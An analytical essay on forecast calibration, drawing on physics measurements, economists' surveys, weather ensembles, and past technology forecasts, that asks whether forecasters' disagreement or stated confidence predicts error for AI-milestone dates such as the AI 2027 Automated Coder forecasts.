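The economist Robin Hanson summarized the broader results on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Of 306 estimates of particle properties, 7% had errors larger than their 98% intervals allowed, when only 2% should have. In seven other sets of measurements, with 14 to 40 estimates each, the share ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%. Ordinary people in psychology experiments do about as badly, with shares from 5% to 50%, according to a draft report of the US Climate Change Science Program, CCSP (2008).

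In Physics Today's *Systematic errors in physical constants*, the statistician W. J. Youden complained that when two laboratories measured the same constant, their results nearly always differed by a large multiple of the error either had stated. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, found that the problem persisted in 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, physics and other fields. A bell curve predicts disagreements of five standard deviations in about one in 1.7 million comparisons. They were up to 100,000 times as common as that, or roughly one in twenty comparisons in the worst fields.

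Hanson's readers offered other explanations. Journals may prefer surprising values, which would make published error bars look too narrow even if every team had calculated its own correctly. Hanson answered that nearly all studies in this part of physics get published. Another reader, Perry Metzger, objected to widening everyone's error bars. He argued that laboratories use different instruments and make different systematic errors, so probably only some of them are overconfident, and widening all the bars would hide where the good measurements cluster. Hanson thought physicists who had seen their field's record should correct for it anyway.

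An error bar covers only the errors that someone thought to include, and Millikan's did not allow for a wrong value for the viscosity of air. The AI 2027 simulations have the same limitation. Their intervals come from varying inputs the authors chose, and in April 2025 those did not include the rate at which the superexponential curve speeds up. This is a good reason for the authors to add their own judgement afterwards, as they do, but that judgement also has to be calibrated.

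### Economists and the length of the forecast

The Survey of Professional Forecasters has asked economists for probabilities since 1968. Each quarter, the economists divide 100% among ranges of growth or inflation, such as 1% to 2%, for the current year and the next. Campbell and Moore analysed 16,559 of these forecasts in *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*. The economists were on average 53% confident that they had picked the right range and were right 23% of the time. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) pointed out that forecasters who were 100% confident were right about two-thirds of the time.

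The result doesn't seem to be an accident of the analysis. According to *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024), a short notice in a psychology periodical, Campbell and Moore explored one half of the data, checked the findings on the other, and gave priority to those that held in both. They found that the economists were too sure of their answers but showed little optimistic bias. More experienced forecasters were right more often, but they were also more confident, so experience didn't eliminate the overprecision.

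The economists' calibration differed greatly between long and short horizons, which a single average over all these forecasts hides. In Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), Marco Del Negro of the New York Fed used surveys from 1982 to 2022 to compare each economist's squared error with the variance of their stated distribution. The ratio should average one for a calibrated group. For forecasts made between one and two years ahead, it was between two and four for both growth and inflation. Because the ratio is in squared units, the distributions should have been about 1.4 to 2 times as wide. For forecasts made less than a year ahead, the ratio fell below one, so the economists' errors were slightly smaller than their distributions implied.

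These estimates are rough because forty years include only a few recessions. The growth ratio was clearly above one only at seven and eight quarters ahead, and the margin of error for the inflation ratio always included one.

Using different methods and data up to 2010, Clements (2012), in *Subjective and Ex Post Forecast Uncertainty*, also found that economists were underconfident. In the fourth quarter of a year, their average forecast of that year's growth was accurate enough to justify a 95% interval of about half a percentage point on either side, but their own distributions implied a full point. For inflation forecasts made in the same quarter, stated uncertainty was about two and a half times the actual uncertainty.

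Part of the reason is that much of the outcome is already known. A year's growth over the previous year is a weighted sum of seven quarterly growth rates. The first quarter of the year has the largest weight, 1, and the last quarter has a weight of only 0.25. By the fourth quarter, a forecaster is missing only that last figure. If quarterly growth rates are independent and equally variable, the remaining uncertainty is the square root of 1/44, or about 15%, of what it was nearly two years earlier. The economists narrowed their distributions, but by much less than their errors shrank. Some may have had a reason to keep them wide. Clements, Rich and Tracy (2022), in *Surveys of Professionals*, suggest that a respondent may care less about a good score than about the outcome falling well inside the likely range.

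Campbell and Moore's result is hard to reconcile completely with underconfidence at short range. They counted an outcome in the neighbouring range as a miss, whereas the other two studies measured the size of the errors. Their data also go back to 1968, while Clements started in 1981. Before 1981, the survey's output questions concerned output's value in current prices, and some of the inflation questions covered different years. These differences may not account for all of the wide gap between 53% confidence and 23% accuracy.

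Del Negro's second test matters more for co-authors. Even if everyone's intervals are too narrow, wider ones might still go with larger errors, and a reader could then use the widths to judge which forecasts are less reliable. In Liberty Street Economics' *Can Professional Forecasters Predict Uncertain Times?* (2024), Del Negro measured how much the typical error grew with stated uncertainty. A value of one means that an economist who is 50% more uncertain typically makes errors 50% larger, and zero means that stated uncertainty is unrelated to the size of the errors.

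For output growth, the answer was close to zero at horizons beyond about a year and statistically indistinguishable from one at three quarters or less. For inflation, it was 0.2 to 0.5 at the longer horizons and rose towards one as the date being forecast approached.

In growth forecasts made more than a year ahead, economists who were more uncertain than their colleagues didn't make larger errors, and neither did individual economists when they felt less sure than usual. Stated uncertainty varied widely, with some economists regularly giving a standard deviation below one percentage point and others above two. That far ahead, these differences mostly reflected the economists themselves and gave very little information about the economy.

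For the August 2026 forecasts, this means that the widths of the intervals, three years for Kokotajlo and forty-three for Lifland, aren't a reliable sign that Kokotajlo knows more or that Lifland will miss by more.

### A forecast with one outcome

The arrival of the first Automated Coder is a single event, so its date will be a weak test of an author's intervals. Suppose a reader thinks an author's 80% intervals are equally likely to contain 80% of outcomes or only 50%. If the Automated Coder arrives inside the interval, the reader's probability that the author is well calibrated should rise from 50% to 62%. If it arrives outside, the probability should fall to 29%. Either result would come too late to help the reader judge this forecast.

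Past forecasts over similar time spans don't make up for this. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* reviewed past exercises that looked ten or more years ahead and mainly found that one could learn little from them. Many were too vague to score, the information needed to check the others was often hard to find, and few forecasters had stated how confident they were.

The economists' record suggests that the forecasters' intervals are more likely to be too narrow than too wide. The economists were overprecise when little of the outcome had yet happened, and most of the progress needed for an Automated Coder may also still lie ahead. But the size of the correction doesn't carry over. Doubling the distance from Kokotajlo's median to each end of the 80% interval would put the late end in September 2032, which is reasonable enough, but the early end in March 2026, five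 months before the forecast was made.

Lifland's interval runs from June 2027 to 2070, but even an interval that wide can be too narrow at one end. The early end was only ten months away, and an arrival before it would have surprised Lifland as much as one after 2070. In November 2026 the group was surprised by how much AI was already speeding up AI progress, which pointed to an earlier arrival.

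AI forecasters may eventually be as well calibrated as economists are at short range, but they won't know when they have reached that point. An economist in October knows that one quarter of the year remains. AI forecasters can't look up whether the Automated Coder is a year away, although data on coding uplift and company revenue might begin to show it.

### Can training or testing fix it?

The standard reply is that people can unlearn overprecision. The best evidence comes from a three-year tournament in which thousands of people estimated the chances of political events around the world. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore and Swift (2017) found that the forecasters' confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about three percentage points, and that training and teamwork together cut the excess to one point.

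Even a few hours of practice may improve calibration. The consultant Douglas Hubbard has trained more than a thousand people on quiz questions and reports that most of them become calibrated. He also maintains that the training improves real forecasts, and a non-randomized controlled trial supports this. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, cites these results but notes that calibration alone is easy to achieve. Someone who answers "true, with 50% confidence" to every statement in a list, half of them true, is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which statements are true. However, Colson and Cooke report that experts do no better than other people on general-knowledge quiz questions, and that an expert's score on them doesn't predict performance on questions from the expert's own field.

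The economists don't fit this reply well. They forecast for a living and learn their errors every quarter, but their forecasts more than a year ahead were still overprecise. Feedback may work best when it comes soon after the forecast and covers many separate questions, as it did in the tournament.

One could score the AI 2027 authors by Cooke's method, with a dozen questions about next year's benchmark results, AI company revenues and staff surveys. Lifland's first place on the RAND leaderboard is already similar evidence. But the questions would have to resolve soon, and in the New York Fed results the same group of people did well at three quarters ahead and badly at eight. The Great Lakes study had the same weakness. Its experts earned their weights on figures for 2006 and then forecast the catch for 2025, so the test did not check how their intervals would hold up over nineteen years.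 A bad score on next year's questions would be a good reason to distrust an author's forecast for 2035, but a good score would be a much weaker reason to trust it.

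## Does the gap predict error better than stated confidence?

For forecasts several years ahead, the gap between co-authors' dates and their stated confidence both look like weak predictors of error. The gap doesn't reflect any error the co-authors share. Stated confidence is not obviously better, because in forecasts of growth more than a year ahead, economists who stated more uncertainty didn't make larger errors. One may still predict error better than the other, and anyone with enough resolved forecasts can test this by comparing both with the actual errors.

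### What a fair test needs

Suppose Osei, Brandt and Ferreira forecast the building times of several hundred tunnels, and a client files every forecast and its stated uncertainty before digging starts. Once a tunnel opens, the client can work out the squared error of the engineers' average forecast. The client already has the variance of their forecasts around that average and the average variance they stated. A regression then estimates how the error depends on the two clues:

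squared error = a + b × variance between forecasts + c × average stated variance + d × horizon + e × difficulty

The coefficient b is the rise in expected squared error for each extra unit of disagreement when the other terms stay the same, and c is the same for stated uncertainty. Their ideal values depend on what the forecasts represent:

| What the forecasts represent | b | c |
|---|---|---|
| Each forecast is one possible future, with no uncertainty of its own | 1 | 0 |
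| Each engineer's stated variance correctly covers all of that engineer's likely error, and the group is large | −1 | 1 |
| Each engineer's stated variance omits the chance that a colleague's view is right | 1 | 1 |

The middle row has a minus sign because averaging cancels the engineers' independent errors. In the earlier example, the engineers share an error with a standard deviation of 4 years, and each adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 years. A well-calibrated engineer therefore states a variance of 20 (16 + 4). The average forecast of a large group has an error variance of 16, which is the stated variance minus the disagreement. For a given stated uncertainty, a wider gap means that more of the error will cancel. The client therefore can't tell from logic alone whether a wide gap means a larger error in the combined forecast, and has to estimate b from outcomes.

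The equation includes the horizon because errors usually grow with it, and so do both clues in many fields. If the client mixed tunnels due in two years with tunnels due in ten, a wide gap could appear to predict large errors even if it only showed which tunnels were further off. The equation includes difficulty for a similar reason. Engineers may disagree more about mountain tunnels and also make larger errors on them, but a client who knows that a tunnel goes through a mountain can expect larger errors without looking at the gap. The measure of difficulty has to be available in advance, such as how much similar tunnels have overrun.

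The group should also stay the same, because a change in its members can change the spread even when nothing about the tunnels has changed. Finally, the questions have to be reasonably independent. A survey that asks every quarter about growth over the next year produces four overlapping forecasts a year, and a single recession can make all four wrong.

### The best that a gap can do

Meteorologists have the best data for such a test, because they issue forecasts every day and soon see the outcomes. A weather centre runs its model dozens of times, starting each run from slightly different conditions that fit the observations about equally well. Meteorologists call the set of runs an *ensemble*, and they call the link between its spread and the error of its average the *spread-skill relation*.

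In a perfect ensemble, the real weather behaves like one more run. If the runs for next Tuesday's temperature vary around a central value with variance s², the real temperature does too. The average of n runs varies around the same value with variance s²/n. The two deviations are independent, so the error of the average has variance s² + s²/n. Over many forecasts, the typical error is therefore close to the spread, 1% larger with 50 runs and 15% larger with three.

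The spread matches the error much less closely for single forecasts. Suppose half of all days are calm, with a spread of 1 degree, and half are unsettled, with a spread of 3 degrees, and the errors follow a bell curve. The average error is 0.8 degrees on calm days and 2.4 degrees on unsettled ones, so the spread is a very good guide to the average error. But forecasts for unsettled days are still often nearly right, and in a random pair of one calm and one unsettled day, the calm day has the larger error about one time in five.

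The correlation between spread and the size of the error over all these days is only 0.51, even though the ensemble has no flaws. If the spread varied less, staying within about 25% of its usual size on two days in three, the correlation would be about 0.3. If the errors follow a bell curve, the correlation can't exceed 0.8, however much the spread varies.

A modest correlation with error is weak evidence that a measure such as the gap is uninformative, and small samples make that evidence weaker. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation, a researcher needs about 30 independent forecasts if the correlation is 0.5 and about 85 if it is 0.3. A clearer check is to group forecasts by spread and compare the average error with the average spread in each group, but this also needs a long record.

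All the runs of a real ensemble from one model share that model's faults, such as a crude treatment of clouds, and ensembles have often been too narrow, especially for conditions near the ground. Meteorologists commonly correct them with a regression like the client's but simpler, in which the error variance equals a + b × ensemble variance. They estimate a and b from past forecasts. If the spread doesn't help predict the size of the error, b is near zero and the forecast has nearly the same width every day, based on the usual size of past errors.

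A co-author's median summarizes many possible futures, while each run in a weather ensemble is only one, so two co-authors can share a median and both be very unsure. The runs also drift apart as they forecast further ahead, because small differences in their starting conditions grow. Economists' disagreement about economic growth, however, hardly changed between forecasts one quarter ahead and five quarters ahead.

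### What surveys of economists show

*Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction* (Zarnowitz and Lambros, 1987) treats agreement among forecasters as separate from their confidence, since forecasters who agree may all be sure or all be unsure.

Zarnowitz and Lambros could compare stated uncertainty with the spread of point forecasts because the survey now known as the Survey of Professional Forecasters asked the same people for both probability distributions and point forecasts. Their 1983 working paper, which was the basis for the article, matched 3,378 distributions with point forecasts by the same economists for 1969 to 1981. About four to five months before the end of the forecast year, average stated uncertainty about total output in current prices exceeded the spread in every year. At seven to eight months it did so in all but two years, and at longer horizons the differences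 were much smaller and less regular. For inflation, stated uncertainty was larger in 40 of the 46 comparisons.

The researchers discarded 116 replies that put all the probability in a single range. This raised the average stated uncertainty, but there were too few such replies to account for the pattern. A reader who used the spread to measure uncertainty would usually have been too confident. The average forecast was also too low in 34 of 46 cases for output and 38 of 46 for inflation, a shared bias that the spread could not have revealed.

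Comparing disagreement with stated confidence doesn't show whether either predicts error. In 1994, McNees, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, compared the range of forecasts with the error of their average, using the Blue Chip survey's October forecasts of the following year's growth for 1978 to 1992. The correlation was −0.19, so the average forecast was, if anything, slightly worse when the forecasters agreed. He found no significant link for five other quantities either, including unemployment and housing starts. The highest correlation was 0.19, and it fell to −0.31 without the forecast for 1982.

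Part of the problem was that forecasters joined and left the survey. When McNees followed only the twelve who had forecast everything every year, the correlations were higher, up to 0.33, though still not significant. But he compared their spread with the average of their individual errors, which makes the gap look like a better predictor of error. Each forecaster's error includes their distance from the group, so individual errors tend to be larger when the group disagrees, even if the average forecast is no worse.

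The test also covered only fifteen years, and with so little data a correlation has to reach about 0.51 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Even a perfect ensemble can have a correlation of only 0.3, so McNees's results can't rule out that the gap helps predict error. They do show that close agreement was no reason to expect a small error.

McNees had a more favorable view of stated uncertainty. He studied 33 economists who had each given 10 to 25 probability distributions for inflation four quarters ahead, and concluded that most could anticipate how uncertain their forecasts were. With so few forecasts from each economist, the evidence on any one of them was thin.

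The best result for the gap comes from Krueger and Nolte (2016), in *Disagreement versus uncertainty*. They predicted the full distribution of outcomes for the American economy, using only what forecasters had reported at the time. A one-parameter model based on changes in the spread of point forecasts over time performed well. Models that drew more elaborate information from the forecasts risked overfitting past data. So changes in the gap helped somewhat to set the width of a forecast, at least after a long record had shown how to convert one into the other.

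The correction also has to stay valid as conditions change. In Lahiri and Sheng's theory, disagreement does not include the variance of future shocks, so changes in disagreement track changes in uncertainty only while that variance is stable. In the American survey, they found a meaningful link between the two only when the economy was calm.

Gianna Boero and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between disagreement and stated uncertainty in a Bank of England survey, but the correlation came mainly from the start of the 2008 financial crisis. They concluded that large swings in disagreement were informative and small ones were not. In *A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement*, Rich and Tracy (2018) tested whether the link differed between calm and turbulent times in the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters. They found no link large enough to matter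 either before or after the crisis.

Glas (2020), in *Five dimensions of the uncertainty–disagreement linkage*, used the same survey up to the end of 2018 and also judged disagreement a poor stand-in for stated uncertainty. The strength of the link between the two depended on the quantity forecast, the horizon and how disagreement was measured. The link was weaker within the periods before and after the recession than over the whole sample, so some of it probably came from the shift between those periods. Glas also found that stated uncertainty was related to general uncertainty about policy, while disagreement was more closely related to the swings that investors expected in financial markets, so the two measures seem to track partly different things.

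A sudden widening of the gap between forecasters is therefore probably worth noticing, while an ordinary change in it is not. If the gap between the AI 2027 authors jumped from two years to ten, that would deserve more attention than a change of a few months between updates.

Stated uncertainty has a similar weakness, since some of its movement is easy to predict. Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty*, compared euro-area economists' inflation forecasts from 1999 to 2026 with the variance they stated. When the economists expected inflation below the central bank's 2% target, their stated uncertainty did not depend on how far below it was. Above the target, the average variance rose by 0.86 squared points for each point of expected inflation. This pattern accounted for 70% of the variation between surveys. A fair test therefore includes expected inflation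 among its measures of difficulty. Otherwise, stated uncertainty would get credit for a pattern that readers could have worked out from the point forecasts.

### The forecaster who stands apart

The study that seems to favour the gap most clearly is Rich and Tracy (2017), in *The Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement and Their Roles in Economic Prediction*. They used the European survey's forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment one year ahead, from 1999 to 2014, with about 50 economists in each round. Their regression resembles the client's, but each observation is one economist in one survey:

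size of the economist's miss = a + b₁ × stated uncertainty + b₂ × distance from the others + economist effect + period effect

Stated uncertainty is the distance between the 25% and 75% quantiles of the economist's distribution. Distance from the others is the average gap between the economist's point forecast and everyone else's. The economist effect accounts for people who are consistently more or less accurate than others, and the period effect accounts for surveys in which everyone did well or badly.

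| Quantity | b₁ (stated uncertainty) | b₂ (distance from the others) | Share of variation due to the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 0.00 | 0.37 | 91% |
| Inflation | 0.06 | 0.66 | 80% |
| Unemployment | −0.02 | 0.61 | 73% |

An economist whose growth forecast was a point further from the others typically missed by 0.37 points more. All three coefficients on distance were clearly above zero. Stated uncertainty had no clear link with the size of the miss, and its coefficient for inflation, 0.06, was only weakly significant.

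When Rich and Tracy scored the whole distribution instead of the point forecast, the economists who stated more uncertainty did worse. This is partly because one of the two scores was the average distance between the outcome and all the values in the distribution, which increases when a distribution centered near the outcome gets wider.

The individual economist accounted for 41% to 46% of the variation in stated uncertainty, and the period for 8% to 11%. How far an economist's forecast was from the others' depended far more on the period than on the economist. Economists whose forecasts were further from the others' also revised their next forecasts more, while those who stated more uncertainty didn't.

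These results are about individuals, though, and don't show that a group's spread predicts the group's error. The three engineers forecast that a tunnel would take 4, 6 and 11 years. On average, Ferreira's 11 is 6 years from the other two forecasts, Osei's 4 is 4.5 years away and Brandt's 6 is 3.5. If the tunnel takes six years, Ferreira has the largest error, but if it takes twenty, all three are badly wrong and Ferreira has the smallest error. The regression's coefficient on distance reflects how often the first kind of case outweighs the second. It would be near one if outcomes always fell in the middle of the group, and near zero if they always fell far outside it.

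Because the regression includes a period effect, it can't test whether the group's spread predicts error. Each survey has one spread and one error for its average forecast, so if every economist did worse when the spread was wide, the regression would attribute that to the period. Most of the variation in accuracy was between periods, while an economist's distance from the others explained less than 3% of the total for any of the three quantities. Testing the group's spread would require explaining the differences between periods, and sixteen years of overlapping forecasts contain only a few independent periods.

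For co-authors, the result supports a small preference for the middle forecast. In April 2025, Lifland's median of 2030 was on average 2.5 years from the other two medians, compared with 3.5 years for Jurkovic's 2028 and 4 years for FutureSearch's 2033. Other things being equal, the economists' record makes 2030 a slightly safer choice, but it doesn't indicate how large an error all three might share.

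### Hard questions and good forecasts

AI systems can produce hundreds of forecasts at once, which makes it easier to test their disagreement. Ramdowar (2026), in *When AI Advisors Agree*, examined 928 forecasts of price changes over about three months, for 232 assets, mostly shares. Seven AI "advisors" had made each forecast. All of them were versions of Google's Gemini with different instructions, and their labels included Sherlock Holmes and Niccolò Machiavelli. Ramdowar averaged the seven forecasts, sorted the cases into quarters by how much the advisors disagreed, and compared the average with the simplest possible forecast, that the price would not change. These are the average errors in percentage points:

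| Disagreement among the advisors | Error of their average | Error of "no change" |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 10.31 | 9.89 |
| Second quarter | 13.14 | 13.09 |
| Third quarter | 16.10 | 15.81 |
| Highest quarter | 21.05 | 21.15 |

In the middle column, the error doubles from about 10 points to 21 as the advisors disagree more, but the forecast that ignored the advisors had almost the same pattern. The advisors disagreed more about assets whose prices moved more, and large moves are hard for any method to predict. The middle column alone therefore doesn't show that agreement is a sign of a good forecast.

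A reader could have found those assets without the advisors. In the four batches of forecasts, the advisors' disagreement had a correlation of between 0.56 and 0.69 with how much each price had fluctuated over the previous 60 trading days. The quarter of cases with the steadiest prices had an average error of 8.0 points, compared with 10.3 for the quarter with the least disagreement, but that advantage vanishes without the first batch. In a regression that included past fluctuations, the size of the forecast and recent price trends, disagreement had no detectable link with the error.

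The gap may identify hard questions, on which every forecaster is likely to be far off, or good forecasts, on which these particular forecasters beat a naive guess. Ramdowar found that it identified hard questions, but found no sign that it identified good forecasts. An investor who trusted the advisors more when they agreed would have ended up with assets that were easier to forecast, without getting better advice.

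Even the seven advisors' agreement on direction was hard to interpret. When at least six of them agreed on whether a price would rise, fall or stay roughly flat, the direction of their average forecast was right 53% of the time, compared with 44% when fewer agreed. But when fewer agreed, a simple majority vote was right 54% of the time, so the apparent advantage of agreement came from averaging the forecasts instead of counting votes.

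The study has clear limits. The advisors showed almost no skill. The correlation between their forecasts and the outcomes was 0.03, and their average forecast was slightly less accurate overall than a forecast of "no change". Half of the average forecasts were for changes of about 3 points or less, so they couldn't be much more or less accurate than a forecast of no change. The four batches covered overlapping months of one year. Ramdowar founded the company that runs the advisors, though the results were unfavorable to its product. The data didn't include the advisors' stated confidence, so the study compares the gap only with past volatility.

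Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) measured both disagreement and stated confidence in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, but for scoring text rather than forecasting. They asked seven AI models from different companies to score 1,946 company earnings calls on qualities such as sentiment and clarity, and to report their confidence. The models' disagreement about a call was unrelated to the errors that financial analysts later made about the company. The models' stated confidence didn't help either, because it varied little and pairs of highly confident models agreed no more than other pairs. Only about a third of the variation in scores came from differences between calls that the models' scores had in common. The rest came from the models themselves, much as a gap between human experts can reflect who took part.

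Forecasting tournaments would suit the full test better, since they have many questions with clear outcomes and record every forecast in advance. Most of their questions have yes or no answers, so stated confidence is the distance of a probability from 50%. If a group's average probability is 70% and such averages are well calibrated, the expected squared error is 0.21 (0.7 × 0.3), whether everyone said 70% or the answers ran from 40% to 100%. The gap would help predict error only if, among questions with the same average probability, those with wider gaps had larger squared errors. Tournament questions also tend to resolve within about a year, so the result might not hold for forecasts of a date in the 2030s.

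To judge how wrong a forecast date for an AI milestone may be, it is enough to recognize that the question is hard. But AI milestones have no price history to show how hard they are to predict. The nearest equivalent is how much each forecaster's own date has moved, which varies widely between forecasters. Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland's median for AGI moved by 29 years, while Kokotajlo's never moved by more than two years at a time.

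### Agreement from old information

People can also agree because none of them has seen anything new for a while. Shrestha, Subedi and Shrestha (2026) model this mathematically in *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information*. In their model, several people forecast the same changing quantity with the same correct method, but each sees its exact value only occasionally. Their forecasts differ only because some looked more recently than others.

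In the main version, the quantity drifts back towards a long-run average. In each period it keeps a fraction ρ of its distance from the average and receives a random shock. Someone whose information is a periods old forecasts the long-run average plus ρᵃ times the distance last seen. As the information ages, that second part shrinks to nothing. If S² is the variance of the quantity over the long run, the variance of the forecast error is:

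v(a) = S² × (1 − ρ²ᵃ)

This rises with age towards S². The expected squared difference between two forecasts, one based on information m periods old and the other on information g periods older, is:

D = S² × ρ²ᵐ × (1 − ρ²ᵍ)

This falls towards zero as m grows. The table uses Shrestha and colleagues' illustrative values (ρ = 0.85 and shocks with a standard deviation of 1), with one forecaster's information always three periods older than the other's.

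| Ages of the two forecasters' information | Typical gap | Uncertainty of the better informed | Uncertainty of the worse informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 3 periods | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 |
| 5 and 8 periods | 0.66 | 1.70 | 1.83 |
| 10 and 13 periods | 0.29 | 1.86 | 1.88 |

In the first row, the two disagree widely because one of them knows the exact answer. In the last row, they nearly agree because both have fallen back on the long-run average, and both are almost as uncertain as they could be. Shrestha and colleagues call this kind of agreement *stale consensus*. Using the gap to measure uncertainty would therefore rank the rows in reverse.

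In this model, the expected square of the gap always equals the extra mean squared error of the forecaster with the older information. In the middle row, the two error variances are 3.336 and 2.894, and their difference of 0.44 is the square of the typical gap, 0.66. The gap therefore measures how much worse one forecast is than the other, but not how accurate the better one is. This fits the European survey, where distance from the others predicted which economists would do worse, but most of the variation in accuracy depended on the period.

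Stale consensus, in which forecasters agree because their information is old, depends on the quantity tending to return to an average. If it has no such tendency, as is roughly true of a share price, the gap between two forecasts depends only on how much older one forecaster's information is than the other's. The gap then stays the same size while everyone's uncertainty keeps growing. AI progress is probably closer to this case, so old information would not by itself bring AI forecasters' dates together. It could if they all fell back on the same default, such as extending METR's published trend. Their dates might then be close because they shared that default, and would stay close however old the last measurement was.

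### The results by horizon

Most of these results are for forecasts no more than two years ahead. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was fifteen months away, but Lifland's was more than three years away. The table includes the New York Fed's results on stated uncertainty for comparison.

| Source | Forecasts and horizon | The gap | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zarnowitz and Lambros | US output and inflation, about 4 to 14 months | Usually smaller than stated uncertainty, above all at short range | Changed much less over time than the gap |
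| McNees | US economy, the following year | No significant link with error | Most economists could anticipate their uncertainty about inflation |
| Lahiri and Sheng | US economy, several horizons | Tracks uncertainty in calm periods, and best at short range | Used as the yardstick for the gap |
| Krueger and Nolte | US economy | Changes in it helped to predict the range of outcomes | Not tested |
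| New York Fed | US growth and inflation, up to two years | Not tested | Went with the size of errors at short range, but for growth not beyond about a year |
| Rich and Tracy | Euro-area economy, one year | Individuals far from the others made larger errors | No clear link with errors in point forecasts |
| Glas | Euro-area economy, several horizons | Generally a poor substitute for stated uncertainty | Used as the yardstick for the gap |
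| Ramdowar | Asset prices, about three months | Went with larger errors, but no more than for a "no change" forecast | Not recorded |

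## What past technology forecasts show

Economists and meteorologists rarely forecast more than two years ahead, and they forecast quantities that already exist. A forecast of when the Automated Coder will arrive is more like the forecasts experts made in 1964 of when fusion power would arrive, or in 2022 of when an AI would win a gold medal in mathematics. Records of such forecasts often include the spread of a group's answers, less often how unsure each forecaster was, and only sometimes an outcome clear enough to score.

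### How often a good group would miss

Suppose Osei, Brandt and Ferreira each forecast when a tunnel will open, and the true date behaves like a fourth forecast drawn from the same distribution. The true date is then equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth among the four dates, so the tunnel has a one-in-four chance of opening before all three forecasts and the same chance of opening after them. With n forecasters, the true date falls outside the range of their forecasts with probability 2/(n + 1), which is two-thirds for two forecasters, half for three and a fifth for nine.

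The gap between two forecasts is also a poor guide to how far off they will be. If the two forecast dates and the actual date all follow the same bell curve, the actual date will fall outside the forecasts by at least the gap between them one time in three. A single miss of that size is therefore weak evidence against a small group of forecasters.

Large panels usually publish the range that covers the middle half of their answers. If the outcome is like one more panelist's answer, it should fall inside that range about half the time. It will fall inside less often if the panelists share an error or moved towards each other's answers during discussion.

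### Forecasts from the 1960s and 1970s

At RAND in 1964, Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer ran the best-known early Delphi study of future technology. Eighty-two experts took part, in six panels on subjects such as automation, space and population. For each event, Gordon and Helmer reported the panel's median date and the range of the middle half of its answers. Those ranges measure how much the panelists disagreed, not how unsure each one was.

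The panel on scientific breakthroughs expected controlled fusion power around 1985, and the middle half of its answers ran from about 1980 to 2000. By 2000 no reactor had released more energy from fusion than it took to heat the fuel. The outcome therefore fell outside that range, and at least three-quarters of the panel had given dates that were too early.

For automatic language translators the median was 1972, and the middle half of the answers covered only about eight years. The panelists agreed closely on a date for an event they hadn't clearly defined, so whether they were right depends on what counts as a translator. The US Air Force was using a program to translate Russian by 1970. But in 1966 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences had found machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human work, and free translation on the web came only in the late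 1990s.

The population panel's forecasts are easier to score. The panel expected about 4.3 billion people in 1984 and 5.1 billion in 2000, but the actual figures were 4.8 billion and 6.1 billion. As early as 1958, United Nations demographers had projected more than six billion for 2000 with a simple projection of births and deaths, which was more accurate than the panel's forecast.

Other forecasts from the period are harder to use because the forecasters gave no probabilities. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser 2016) discusses a later check of that list by Richard Albright, who judged that fewer than half had arrived on time, although the share was about 80% in computing and communications.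 "Very likely" was therefore too strong for the list as a whole, though about right for computing and communications.

Japan has the longest series of technology forecasts. Its government has run a national Delphi survey about every five years since the early 1970s, which asks thousands of specialists when they expect hundreds of developments to happen. Two decades after the first survey, the country's science-policy institute judged that somewhat under 30% of the developments had fully happened and about two-thirds had happened at least in part. These figures don't show whether the specialists did worse on the developments they disagreed about.

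*The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a 1977 paper that looks back on the RAND studies, describes slight disenchantment with the field by then. It proposes judging forecasts by whether they help planners separate genuine from avoidable uncertainty, rather than by how uncertain they are. By that standard, the fusion forecast was more useful than the translator forecast. Its twenty-year range came from a real scientific unknown, whereas the panel could have removed much of the doubt about translators by defining the term.

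### Energy costs

Energy researchers have asked specialists for probability ranges on future costs, and enough time has passed to check some of them. In 2021 Jing Meng and three colleagues compared cost forecasts for six energy technologies with the actual costs in 2019. The forecasts came from experts and from simple models that extend a technology's past fall in cost, either over time or as manufacturers produce more of it.

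Model-based forecasts did better overall than expert forecasts, but both underestimated progress for nearly every technology. Meng and colleagues thought the likely cause was a change across the whole energy sector, driven by government policies and markets. Such a change leads to shared errors because it affects the costs of many technologies at once, and neither experts nor past trends account for it. The experts' ranges for 2030 costs were generally narrower than the models', even though the experts had been less accurate.

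Wind power costs also surprised forecasters. Ryan Wiser and colleagues surveyed 163 wind specialists in 2015 and ran a new survey in 2020. Between the surveys, costs fell far more than the first group had predicted, and the second group's forecast for 2050 costs was about half the first group's. Such a large revision in five years suggests that the first group's ranges were too narrow.

### The 2022 tournament

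Anyone who concluded that experts are too cautious about green technology would have done badly in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the organizers paid participants to share their best arguments, but that four months of discussion changed neither side's views much. The stalemate over extinction risk led to the adversarial collaboration of 2023.

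By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had outcomes. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* includes the results, and three of them show the two groups' central forecasts most clearly:

| Question | Median domain expert | Median superforecaster | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | About 2030 | About 2035 | July 2025 |
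| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $3.50 per kg | $4.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, 2024 | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

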